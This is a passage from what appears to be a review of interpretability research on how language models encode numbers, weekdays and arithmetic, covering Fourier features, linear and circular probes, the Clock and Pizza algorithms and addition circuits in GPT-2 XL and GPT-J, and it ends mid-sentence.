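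Kappa for the original text was lower at period 5 (63.5) than at period 10 (85.4). A number's last digit determines its remainder when divided by 5 (a number ending in 7 leaves remainder 2), so the ten-class probe could be used to find that remainder with at least 87 per cent accuracy. The five-class probe reached only 71 per cent. It has to put numbers ending in 2 and numbers ending in 7 into one class, which is difficult for a linear probe if the two groups lie in different places. A low score can therefore mean that the information is present in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

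Readable remainders may also help with arithmetic. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on addition of six-digit and nine-digit numbers, the one trained on the original text learned much faster than the one trained on resampled numbers. But resampling also destroyed the text's information about the size of numbers, so this comparison cannot isolate the benefit of the remainders.

### Remainders modulo 3, 7 and 9

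In the transformer trained on the original text, kappa was 34.9 for remainders modulo 4 and close to zero modulo 3, 7 and 9. Since 3, 7 and 9 share no factor with 10, a number's last digit doesn't help predict its remainder. For example, 17 and 27 both end in 7, but only 27 is divisible by 3. The kappa values in the next table, again in per cent, show that larger pretrained models have learned some of these remainders.

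| Model | mod 2 | mod 5 | mod 10 | mod 3 | mod 7 | mod 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.8 | 98.4 | 99.4 | −10.4 | −12.8 | −8.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 34.3 | −7.1 | −2.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | −10.2 | 10.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.8 | 84.4 | 92.0 |

Negative values mean the probe did slightly worse than guessing. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, is by far the largest of the eight pretrained models that Fu and colleagues tested, and the only one that scored well modulo 7 or 9. Size does not fully explain the scores, since Mamba-2.8B reached 99.4 modulo 3 while the larger Falcon-Mamba-7B reached only 48.5. The experiments with altered text cannot show what else matters, because the small models never learned these remainders.

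All these scores are for numbers that are a single token. Before training, the tokens for 17 and 27 have unrelated random vectors, so a readable remainder must be something the model learned. This is less clear for numbers that take several tokens. Fu and colleagues also probed middle-layer hidden states at the last token of numbers up to 999,999, and again found near-perfect scores modulo 2, 5 and 10 and chance-level scores modulo 7. But the last token includes the number's last digit, which determines its remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) describes a similar case with numbers written in base 8, where a classifier can read the remainders modulo 2, 4 and 8 directly from the input digits and scores well above chance even on a language model with random weights.

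### Learning remainders from addition

Readable remainders can also arise without training on text. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from random weights only on addition. When the numbers had up to nine digits, training with either optimizer produced sharp peaks, and probes recovered remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. With numbers of up to three digits, the spectra varied with the optimizer and the random starting weights, and the probes stayed near chance. With AdamW, one run eventually learned to add unseen pairs and another never did.

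The difference comes from how the tokenizer splits the answer. Consider $345{,}678 + 210{,}987 = 556{,}665$, with one token for each block of three digits. The last blocks add up to 1,665, but the model has to output 665 and carry 1. In general, each block of the answer is

$$c_i = (a_i + b_i + \gamma_i) \bmod 1000,$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the corresponding blocks of the two inputs and $\gamma_i$ is the carry, 0 or 1. The model therefore has to do modular addition at every position. These transformers also use the same vectors to read tokens and to score possible outputs, so the task acts directly on the number embeddings. It favours waves whose periods divide 1,000, among them 2, 5 and 10.

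A sum such as $345 + 210 = 555$ never wraps around, because the researchers included only three-digit problems with answers up to 999. The training examples would be the same under addition modulo 1,111, so nothing in them favours periods of 2, 5 or 10.

Nine-digit and three-digit addition differ in the number of possible problems as well as in their tokens, since there are only about 500,000 different three-digit problems. A further experiment therefore used six-digit addition throughout and varied the tokenizer. The model developed both the Fourier peaks and the readable remainders when the tokenizer split numbers into blocks of three digits, but neither when most numbers had a single token.

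### Base 15 and base 16

The periods also depend on the base the numbers are written in. Fu and colleagues trained models on six-digit addition in three bases. In base 10, the probes classified remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 perfectly, and in base 15 they did the same for remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the peaks fell at arbitrary periods and the probes performed at chance.

The researchers explain this with the Chinese remainder theorem. If $p$ and $q$ have no common factor, the remainders of a number modulo $p$ and modulo $q$ together determine its remainder modulo $pq$. A model can therefore split addition modulo 15 into addition modulo 3 and addition modulo 5. For $7 + 11$, the remainders modulo 3 are 1 and 2, which add up to 0 modulo 3, and the remainders modulo 5 are 2 and 1, which add up to 3. The only number from 0 to 14 that leaves remainders 0 and 3 is 3, which is the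 remainder of 18 modulo 15. Addition modulo 10 splits in the same way into addition modulo 2 and modulo 5.

The number 16 can't be split this way, because its only factors are powers of 2. For example, 3 and 11 have the same remainders modulo 2 and modulo 8 but different remainders modulo 16. Fu and colleagues argue that without smaller independent problems, training gives the model too little incentive to represent remainders modulo 2.

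This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The theorem shows that the split is possible in bases 10 and 15, but not that training will produce it. A model that adds in base 16 also has to wrap around whenever a digit overflows, so by the argument about tokens, its remainders should also be readable. Models can also learn remainders modulo some powers of 2, since DeepSeek-V3 scores 98.4 modulo 4 and 95.4 modulo 8.

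### Conclusions drawn from a spectrum

Fu and colleagues criticise earlier studies for concluding from Fourier spectra that models had learned modular structure. They name the paper by Zhou and colleagues that first reported the peaks in pretrained models, and work by Neel Nanda and colleagues on a small network trained for modular addition. The inference is unreliable because the LSTM and the frequency table would pass the same test, but the conclusion can still be right. GPT-2 XL, in which Zhou and colleagues studied addition, scores 99.4 for remainders modulo 10.

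The criticism is also weaker where researchers intervened on the model. Kantamneni and Tegmark put fitted helices into GPT-J and its answers changed, which a peak inherited from word frequencies could not explain. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) describes a similar test on small networks that add modulo 31. It measures their accuracy after keeping or removing the strongest Fourier frequencies, with randomly chosen frequencies for comparison, and finds that the networks depend on a small set of frequencies.

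A spectrum is more informative when compared with a suitable baseline. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), which studies how a vision model represents the orientation of curves, notes that a Fourier transform can describe any pattern, including noise, so power at the shorter periods proves nothing by itself. The paper therefore compares the measured power with what orientation and noise alone would produce, and finds that the measured power is about a hundred times larger. For numbers, a natural baseline is the spectrum of how often each number appears in the training text, or the spectrum of a model trained on resampled numbers.

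Fu and colleagues leave open whether representations of weekdays and months can also have Fourier peaks without readable classes. Each residue class modulo 7 contains only one weekday, so with a single vector per day there is no scatter within a class. A test would have to compare many hidden states for the same day in different sentences.

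## What a linear magnitude probe misses

Fu and colleagues showed that a Fourier peak in a set of number vectors can lead a researcher to expect a probe to recover more than it can. A linear magnitude probe can instead lead a researcher to miss structure in the vectors. It fits one straight direction to a number's size or a day's place in the week, and it can score well even when the vectors form a circle, or a line with several circles added to it.

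### What R-squared measures

If the probe predicts $\hat{y}_i$ for a hidden state with label $y_i$, researchers usually report its success as

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2},$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the average label. An $R^2$ of 1 means that every prediction is exact, and 0 means that the probe does no better than answering $\bar{y}$ every time. On examples that played no part in the fit, the value can also be negative.

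A high $R^2$ on such examples shows that the hidden states contain a direction along which the label tends to rise. But $R^2$ measures the errors relative to the spread of the labels, so when the labels span a wide range, it can be high even if the errors are large enough to matter. A high $R^2$ also does not rule out that another shape would fit better.

### A ring of days on a straight scale

Suppose that the seven days lie at equal distances on a perfect circle, and that the probe can use only the plane of that circle. With Monday as 0 and Sunday as 6, the best linear prediction for day $k$ is

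$$\hat{y}_k = 3 - \cos\frac{2\pi k}{7} - 2.08\,\sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}.$$

The constant is the average label. The cosine and sine each average to zero over the week and are uncorrelated, so their weights can be calculated separately. Each weight is $2/7$ times the sum over the seven days of the label multiplied by that coordinate.

| Day | Label | Prediction | Prediction when the fit leaves out this day |
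|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 2.00 | 3.50 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Wednesday | 2 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| Thursday | 3 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Friday | 4 | 4.80 | 5.40 |
| Saturday | 5 | 5.25 | 5.43 |
| Sunday | 6 | 4.00 | 2.50 |

The $R^2$ is 0.66, but the predictions order the days as Tuesday, Wednesday, Monday, Thursday, Sunday, Friday, Saturday, and only Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday round to the right number. The prediction rises by 0.45 from Tuesday to Wednesday and by 1.80 from Wednesday to Thursday, and falls by 2 from Sunday to Monday. These steps all have the same length on the circle, so the predictions don't show that Monday follows Sunday just as Tuesday follows Monday.

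The predictions also depend on where the week starts. If Sunday is labeled 0 and Saturday 6, the predictions change to 2.00 for Sunday and 0.75 for Monday, even though the vectors are the same.

A circular probe in the same plane recovers every day exactly, including a day left out of the fit. On omitted days, the linear magnitude probe does slightly worse than always answering 3. Its squared errors add up to 28.8, compared with 28 for the constant answer, so its $R^2$ falls from 0.66 to slightly below zero.

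For a cycle of $n$ members, the $R^2$ of the full fit is

$$R^2 = \frac{6}{(n^2-1)\,\sin^2(\pi/n)}.$$

This gives 0.63 for the twelve months, but the probe makes only six different predictions for them. January and June share one, for example, as do March and April. For the ten digits, $R^2$ is also 0.63, but the predictions for 4 and 5 are 3.5 and 5.5, and the predictions for the other eight digits all round to the wrong digit. $R^2$ stays above 0.60 however long the cycle is, so a value of about 0.6 could come from a clean circle as well as a noisy line.

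### Seven labels for seven vectors

A linear probe can also fit too well. Real hidden states have thousands of coordinates, and six of them plus a constant are almost always enough for a regression to fit any seven labels exactly. The probe can then reach an $R^2$ of 1 for each of the 5,040 possible orders of the days, even if the vectors contain a perfect ring.

Testing the probe on a day left out of training reveals overfitting. If all seven vectors were perpendicular, a standard regression would fit the six training days exactly but output only its constant term for the seventh. Restricting the probe to a few principal components also helps, provided the researcher computes them without the omitted day.

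In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on the weekday and month embeddings of six models. Their probe matches each vector against sine waves and learns their periods. In every model, it correctly placed 6 of the 7 omitted days and 11 of the 12 omitted months. It always missed the first item on the list. When the researchers reversed the lists, it missed Sunday and December instead, so they suspect that the probe handles the label zero badly.

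An omitted day's vector therefore fits a pattern that the other days determine. But because the probe learns its own periods, the result does not show that this pattern repeats every seven days. The probe also identified many omitted words from "one" to "ten", which do not form a cycle.

### Rough size and last digit

For integers, a linear readout can be too imprecise to recover the last digit, even when its $R^2$ is high. Suppose a linear readout of the numbers from 0 to 99 has a typical error of 3, which gives an $R^2$ of 0.99. If the number is 47, the readout will often fall between 44 and 50, a range that contains seven different last digits. If the errors follow a bell curve, rounding gives the right last digit 13 per cent of the time, hardly better than the 10 per cent from guessing. A circle of period 10 gives the last digit, 7, but not the tens digit.

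The two readouts together identify the number. If the line gives 45 and the circle gives a last digit of 7, the nearest number ending in 7 is 47. This works whenever the line's error is below 5, which is 90 per cent of the time for the same bell curve. When it fails, the result is usually off by exactly 10.

According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, more than 70 per cent of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers to two-digit addition problems are off by exactly 10. This is consistent with a representation that encodes the last digit more reliably than the tens, although the errors could also arise later, when the model converts its result into a token.

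Kantamneni and Tegmark also made a preliminary estimate of how well GPT-J could add using only its linear direction. They took the hidden states after the first layer for the numbers from 0 to 99, reduced them to 50 principal components and fitted a line, with an $R^2$ of 0.997. They then added the positions of two numbers along this line and counted the result as correct if the nearest number was the true answer. For answers below 100, this method was correct less than 20 per cent of the time, compared with more than 80 per cent for GPT-J itself.

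The low figure is about what the $R^2$ would lead one to expect. Over this range, an $R^2$ of 0.997 corresponds to a typical error of 1.6. Adding two independent readings increases the error to 2.2, and if the errors follow a bell curve, the sum falls within half a unit of the right answer only 18 per cent of the time. The estimate may even overstate the line's accuracy, because a fit with 50 components can absorb much of the noise in only 100 numbers. On the other hand, it tests only one simple way of adding, and a network could combine its noisy readings in more elaborate ways.

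Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the circles protect against small errors in a stored number, and compare them to the way people add with decimal digits rather than a slide rule. Levy and Geva make a similar argument. If a model stores 120 as a single value, an error of 1 per cent turns it into 121. On a circle with ten positions, a digit remains readable as long as the error in its angle is below 18 degrees.

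### The case for a line

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, fitted linear magnitude probes to Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, using 9,000 addition questions with numbers of 2 to 10 digits. The probes predicted the base-2 logarithm of each number from the hidden state at its last digit. On held-out questions, $R^2$ was high in every layer, but in every layer fewer than half of the predictions came within 1 per cent of the true number.

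Both results can be true because the numbers span such a wide range. They run from 10 to 10 billion, which is about 30 doublings. If the numbers of each length are spread evenly, a probe that recovered only the number of digits would have an $R^2$ of 0.99. Even with an $R^2$ of 0.999, the typical error would be around 20 per cent.

Zhu and colleagues partly controlled for this by also training probes to predict a random number with the same number of digits as the real one. These probes did worse, so the hidden states must contain more information about size than the number of digits. In Llama 2 7B, predictions from the first layer depended largely on the number of digits, but by layer 10 they closely followed the actual values.

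The researchers also trained small neural networks as probes. These did not clearly outperform the linear probes, so the researchers concluded that the encoding is linear or nearly so. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the networks were also trained to predict the number's logarithm. Mistaking 47 for 48 changes the logarithm by only 0.03, and in a ten-digit number the last digit changes it by around a billionth. A probe's training error therefore barely depends on whether it recovers the last digits, however flexible the probe is.

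To test whether the probe's direction affects the answer, Zhu and colleagues pushed Mistral 7B's hidden states along it while the model solved four-digit additions. The model gave a larger answer in up to 73 per cent of cases. Any increase counted as a success, including one from 6,455 to 12,515. When Levy and Geva adapted the method to aim at a specific number in Llama 3 8B, the model produced that number less than 1 per cent of the time. Moving along the direction therefore affects the answer's size but gives little control over its exact value.

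*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) later found the same limit with the same kind of probe, using numbers in ordinary and scientific notation. In Mistral 7B, the probe's predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.998 and a median error of 2.3 per cent. But in all seven open models studied, comparing the predictions for two numbers was no better than guessing which was larger when the numbers differed by less than about 15 per cent.

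The line may also be specific to the text used to fit it. Probes trained on one notation and tested on the other reached an $R^2$ of only 0.56 and 0.34, and the best $R^2$ on numbers from scientific papers was 0.51.

### The case for digits and waves

Levy and Geva asked Llama 3 8B which of two numbers was larger, using pairs that differed in a single digit. If the model compared positions on a line, 121 and 821 should be easier to tell apart than 121 and 128. It was wrong on 6 per cent of the pairs that differed in the units digit, 3 per cent of those that differed in the tens and 8 per cent of those that differed in the hundreds. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80 per cent of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit, and it was often not the last digit.

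The circular probes for each digit also worked to some extent on number words, which they had never been fitted to. In layer 14 of Llama, they identified 69 per cent of the words from "zero" to "fifty".

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) make the most direct comparison of linear and circular probes in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*. They gave three-digit addition problems to the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and tried to read the first digit of its answer from the hidden state at the equals sign. Linear regression, with its output rounded to a whole number, had low accuracy in all 26 layers. A circular probe, a small neural network and logistic regression each reached about 92 per cent in the last few layers.

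The logistic regression also uses only weighted sums of the coordinates, but it has separate weights for each digit, so it doesn't need the digits to lie in order along one direction. The ordinary regression therefore failed because of its target, a single number that rises from one digit to the next.

Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, recovered whole numbers instead of separate digits. They studied the embeddings of 0 to 999 in models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. There is only one embedding per number, so an ordinary classifier could never identify a held-out number, having learned no weights for it. Their sinusoidal probe avoids this by computing the weights from waves:

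$$f(x) = (W_{\text{out}}\,S)^\top (W_{\text{in}}\,x).$$

$S$ contains a fixed list of sine and cosine values for each integer. $W_{\text{in}}$ reduces the embedding $x$ to 100 coordinates, $W_{\text{out}}$ maps these values to the same 100 coordinates, and the probe outputs the integer that matches best. The sine and cosine values for 347 depend only on the number itself, so the probe can decode 347 even if it wasn't trained on that number.

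The researchers divided the numbers into 20 groups and tested each group with a probe fitted to the others. The sinusoidal probe was nearly perfect for most models, and consistently better than probes based on a line, a logarithmic scale or binary digits. When the researchers shuffled the embeddings among the numbers as a control, accuracy fell to zero.

The exception was OLMo 2 32B. Its embeddings show little of the wave pattern, and the sinusoidal probe did poorly on them, yet the model gets only 0.05 per cent of additions wrong, so accurate addition evidently does not require clear waves in the embeddings. The waves might still appear in later layers. Štefánik and colleagues found them in the hidden states of six other models processing ordinary text, with accuracy above 80 per cent in nearly every case, but they left out models with more than 30 billion parameters.

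Kadlčík and colleagues also connect the waves with arithmetic errors. In OLMo 2 13B, 41 per cent of the addition errors involved a number the probe decoded incorrectly, while none of the subtraction errors in Llama 3 8B did. These shares are hard to interpret without knowing how many correct answers also involved such numbers.

In Llama 3 1B, the probe decoded the embeddings of 0, 4, 977 and 999 incorrectly. When the researchers adjusted these four embeddings to fit the wave pattern, the model's error rate on additions involving those numbers fell from 17.6 to 13.0 per cent.

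### Where the findings agree

| Study | Models | Numbers | Target of the probe | Held-out result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Llama 2 7B and 13B, Mistral 7B | 2 to 10 digits | Logarithm of the number | High $R^2$, but fewer than half within 1% |
| Levy and Geva | Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B | 1 to 2,000 | Angle of each digit | All digits right in 91% and 92% |
| Sun and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Three-digit sums | First digit of the answer | About 92% with a circle, low with a line |
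| Kadlčík and colleagues | Llama 3, Phi 4, OLMo 2 | 0 to 999 | Exact number, through waves | Nearly perfect, except OLMo 2 32B |

Kadlčík and colleagues present their result as contradicting Zhu and colleagues, but the two groups measured different things. Kadlčík and colleagues counted a linear prediction as correct only if it rounded to the exact integer. A linear fit with a typical error of 3 would fail this test and still have an $R^2$ of 0.99. The sinusoidal probe's success also does not rule out a direction that encodes size, because some of the probe's waves can be slow enough to carry information about size.

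The patching experiments of Zhu and colleagues even support the view that models use separate digits. While Mistral 7B was adding 5678 and 1234, they replaced the hidden state at one digit of 5678 with the state at the same place in 9999. Replacing the state at the 5 gave 10,912, which is $9678 + 1234$, and replacing the one at the 6 gave 7,212, which is $5978 + 1234$. A linear probe could read the value of all the digits up to that point from these states, but each swap changed only one digit. Mistral reads numbers one digit at a time, so this may not hold for models that use a single token for each three-digit number.

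Only the claim that a line captures everything about a number conflicts with the other results. Levy and Geva don't claim that circles capture everything, since they accept that a model may store a number in several redundant ways. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) also supports the view that models encode more than a number's size. It attributes 55 to 63 per cent of the variation in the distances between number vectors to the logarithm of the numbers' size, and 8 to 15 per cent to how many digits they have. Neither figure measures the effect of the last digit, so these figures can't show how important the circles are.

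The paper also describes Zhu and colleagues as favouring a linear scale over a logarithmic one, although their probes predicted logarithms. "Linear" in their title refers to how a probe reads the hidden state, not to equal spacing between numbers along the line.

### A procedure for probing

A researcher who wants to know how a model represents days or numbers can combine the strengths of these studies:

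1. Fit a line, a circle and a combination of the two to the same hidden states, reduced to the same small number of dimensions. Convert each output into a day or an integer and count the exact matches, because the $R^2$ of a position and the $R^2$ of a cosine are not comparable. For integers, the combined model can take the last digit from the circle and use the line to choose among the numbers that end in it.

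2. Hold out whole values, and compute any principal components without them. New sentences are not enough if the same number or day occurs in the training set. Zhu and colleagues held out questions, but there are only 90 two-digit numbers, so nearly all of those in the test questions had also appeared in training.

3. Examine where the errors fall. For days and months, check the wrap-around separately, then number the list from a different starting point to find out whether an error belongs to Monday or to the label zero. The model's own answers need the same check. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, is almost perfect on questions about months that stay within the year but much worse on those that pass December, according to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026). For integers, count errors that are multiples of 10 or 100, which point to a single wrong digit.

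4. Shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. With seven days, even a perfect circular fit has a 1 in 360 chance of arising from a random order. If the numbers vary greatly in length, shuffle them only among numbers with the same number of digits, since otherwise a probe that has learned nothing but length will pass.

5. Intervene on the directions that the probe found, and state in advance which answer should result. Levy and Geva required an exact number, a much stricter test than a change in the right direction. But they enlarged the reversed digit component 19 times, the most they could do while the model still answered with a number, so the altered states may have been unlike any that occur naturally. Random directions of the same size provide a comparison. The strength of the intervention should come from a separate set of problems. Štefánik and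 colleagues corrected up to 42 per cent of wrong divisions by steering, but they report the result at the best strength for each layer, which may not carry over to new problems.

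## Adding by rotation: from small networks to integer addition in language models

The most direct way for a model to use the circles in its number vectors would be to add two numbers by adding their angles. Researchers first found this method in small transformers trained only to add modulo a prime. They have since looked for it in language models, where several groups describe integer addition in quite different terms.

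### The Clock algorithm

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. Each input consists of two numbers from 0 to 112 and an equals sign, and the network has to output the remainder when the sum of the numbers is divided by 113. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the $113 \times 113 = 12{,}769$ possible problems and tested it on the rest. It soon memorised the training problems but did poorly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the test problems rose to nearly 100 per cent, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

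By then, the network had placed the numbers on circles. On the circle with frequency $k$, each step from one number to the next is a rotation through $w = 2\pi k/113$, so the number $a$ has the angle $wa$. The network combines the coordinates of the two inputs according to the addition formulas for cosines and sines:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb,$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb.$$

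It then gives every candidate answer $c$ the score

$$\cos w(a+b-c) = \cos w(a+b)\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\sin wc,$$

which is highest when $c$ is the right answer. Finally, it adds up the scores from all its circles. This method is now called the Clock algorithm, because adding hours on a clock face works the same way.

Scoring the answers is easy for a network, since $\cos wc$ and $\sin wc$ are constants that it can store in its weights. The products in the first two formulas are harder to compute because both factors depend on the input. Attention can help by multiplying each token's vector by a weight that also depends on the tokens, so the result can contain a product of two inputs.

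### Three plus four modulo five

For a small example, take $3 + 4$ modulo 5. With $k = 1$, each step is 72 degrees, so 3 is at 216 degrees, with coordinates $(-0.81, -0.59)$, and 4 is at 288 degrees, with coordinates $(0.31, -0.95)$. The addition formulas give

$$\cos w(3+4) = (-0.81)(0.31) - (-0.59)(-0.95) = -0.81,$$
$$\sin w(3+4) = (-0.59)(0.31) + (-0.81)(-0.95) = 0.59.$$

The two angles add up to 504 degrees. This is the same direction as 144 degrees, the point for 2, so the wrap-around needs no separate step. A second circle with $k = 2$ has steps of 144 degrees and gives different scores to the wrong answers.

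| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with k = 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Score with k = 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1.00 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Total | −0.50 | −0.50 | 2.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

A single circle gives the right answer, but additional circles increase the right answer's lead over the other numbers. This matters more with 113 numbers, because on the circle with $k = 1$ the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, so a tiny error could change the result. The network of Nanda and colleagues used five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and no other number would score above 2.6.

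### Evidence from the weights

Nanda and colleagues checked this explanation in several ways. The final weights, which convert the activity of the MLP's 512 neurons into scores, used almost only ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Along each direction, $\cos w(a+b)$ or $\sin w(a+b)$ explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variation in the neurons' combined activity. At frequency 14, the two products in the cosine formula had weights of 44.6 and −43.6, nearly equal and opposite, as the formula requires.

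When the researchers removed the five frequencies from the network, its accuracy fell to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance. A weighted sum of five waves of the form $\cos w(a+b-c)$ explained 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores, and replacing the scores with this sum reduced the error on the test problems.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds a similar calculation in networks trained to multiply modulo a prime. Modulo 5, for instance, the powers of 2 are 1, 2, 4 and 3, and then repeat. Every number from 1 to 4 is therefore a power of 2, and multiplying two of them means adding their exponents modulo 4. For $3 \times 4$, the exponents 3 and 2 add up to 5, which is 1 modulo 4, so the answer is $2^1 = 2$, the remainder when 12 is divided by 5. According to the paper, such networks seemed to need all frequencies at once in earlier studies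 because those studies used a Fourier transform suited to addition. When the numbers were ordered by their exponents, only a few frequencies remained, so an analysis that puts the numbers in the wrong order can miss a network's circles.

### Averaging instead of multiplying

A network that places numbers on circles does not necessarily use the Clock algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention. In the other, attention gave every token the same weight, so the network could not use it to multiply. Both networks placed the numbers on circles and learned the task, but only the one with ordinary attention used the Clock algorithm.

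The network with constant attention took the average of the two input vectors. On a circle with angle $w$ per step, this is the midpoint

$$\frac{E_a + E_b}{2} = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

The part in brackets depends only on the sum and gives the midpoint's direction. The size of the factor in front gives the midpoint's distance from the centre, and a negative factor puts the midpoint in the opposite direction. All pairs with the same sum modulo $p$ therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre. In the example modulo 5, three pairs have the sum 2.

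| Pair | Angles of the inputs | Angle of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 72° and 72° | 72° | 1.00 |
| 0 and 2 | 0° and 144° | 72° | 0.31 |
| 3 and 4 | 216° and 288° | 252° | 0.81 |

Angles of 72 and 252 degrees belong to opposite ends of the same line. The points closest to this line fill two opposite slices of the disc, hence the name Pizza algorithm. The network has to find out which pair of slices contains the midpoint, and it must treat both ends of the line alike. Absolute values are enough for this, and an MLP can compute them easily, since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The resulting score is

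$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c).$$

The second factor is the Clock score, and the first makes the answer less certain when the inputs are far apart on the circle. For example, 1 and 7 are opposite each other on a clock face, as are 2 and 8, so the midpoint of both pairs is the centre. The midpoint is the same even though the sums are 8 and 10. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close.

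More circles solve this problem, because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of the constant-attention network, it answered 32.8 per cent of the problems correctly, compared with 91.4 per cent when they kept three.

### Measurements that separate the two

Gradient symmetricity is one of two measurements that distinguish the algorithms without a full analysis of the weights. It measures how similarly an answer's score responds to small changes in each input vector, using the average cosine similarity between the two gradients. In the Pizza algorithm, the score depends only on the average of the vectors, so changing either one has the same effect. In the Clock algorithm, the effect of changing one vector depends on the other, so the gradients generally differ.

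Distance irrelevance measures how little the correct answer's score depends on the difference $a - b$. It is the score's variation among pairs with the same difference, divided by its variation among all pairs. A low value means that the difference explains most of the variation, as the Pizza formula predicts.

| Measurement | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
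| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

For the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores from a single circle, while the Clock formula explained only 75 per cent. The other network matched the Clock algorithm less exactly. When the researchers kept only one of its circles, the score of the correct answer varied with $a + b$, although under the formula it should be constant. They suspect that the network adds the angles almost perfectly but converts the result into scores less accurately.

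These two networks are clear cases. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention and the width of the network, and found abrupt transitions between the algorithms. They also found networks that ran several imperfect Pizzas in parallel and others that used no circles. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looks for a common description of such solutions, but notes that the number of frequencies a network learns depends on its architecture. So even in a network that only adds, identifying every circle is not enough to determine how it adds.

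### Slow waves and fast waves

In ordinary addition, unlike modular addition, the sum keeps growing as the inputs do, so a model has to find its approximate size as well as its last digit. Zhou and colleagues studied how GPT-2 XL, fine-tuned on addition, finds both. They multiplied each layer's output by the matrix that produces the model's final token scores, which shows how much the layer raises or lowers the score of each possible answer.

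The model reached the right answer gradually. Between layers 20 and 30 of 48, its predictions were often within 10 of the right answer but seldom exact. For $15 + 93$, most MLP layers raised the scores of numbers near 108. The MLP in layer 33 gave higher scores to even numbers, and the attention output in layer 40 had strong waves of periods 5 and 10. A slow wave with period 520 has a broad peak that covers many numbers around 108, and faster waves with peaks at 108 distinguish it from its neighbours. Adding just the five largest waves in the final scores gave 108 the highest total.

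To find out what the attention layers and the MLPs each contribute, the researchers removed either the slow waves (those with periods longer than about 10) or the fast ones from the outputs of one or both. The table shows the resulting accuracy in per cent, compared with 99.74 for the unmodified model.

| Outputs changed | Without slow waves | Without fast waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.12 | 78.36 |
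| MLP | 35.89 | 98.10 |
| Both | 5.94 | 27.08 |

The approximate size of the answer comes almost entirely from the MLPs. The division is less clear for the last digit, which Zhou and colleagues assign to attention. The model still solved 78 per cent of the problems without fast waves in attention, and accuracy dropped to 27 per cent only when the MLPs lost their fast waves too. The MLPs must therefore be able to supply much of the missing information about the last digit.

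The errors fit this account. Without low-frequency waves in the MLPs, the model tended to be wrong by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without high-frequency waves in attention, it was usually wrong by less than 6. A version of GPT-2 XL trained from random weights had no Fourier peaks and often missed the answer by exactly one.

Models that had no fine-tuning on addition make similar mistakes. With four worked examples in the prompt, 93 per cent of GPT-J's errors were multiples of 10, as were 73 per cent of the errors of Phi-2, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters. In both models, the outputs of the last layers also had waves with periods near 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. With no examples, the share was 87 per cent for Google's PaLM 2 and 100 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But nobody outside Google and OpenAI can inspect the hidden states of these three models, and a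 person who forgets to carry the 1 is also off by 10. The pattern suggests that the models determine the last digit separately from the rest, but it does not show that they use waves to do so.

### How a sum forms in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for the Clock algorithm in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, without fine-tuning, using sums $a + b$ of two numbers below 100. GPT-J solved 80.5 per cent of these problems, Pythia 77.2 per cent and Llama 98.0 per cent. These models represent each number as a helix, which combines a line for size with several circles, so they asked whether the models add by rotating the helix for $a$ by the angles for $b$.

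For $17 + 25$, the rotation would work as follows.

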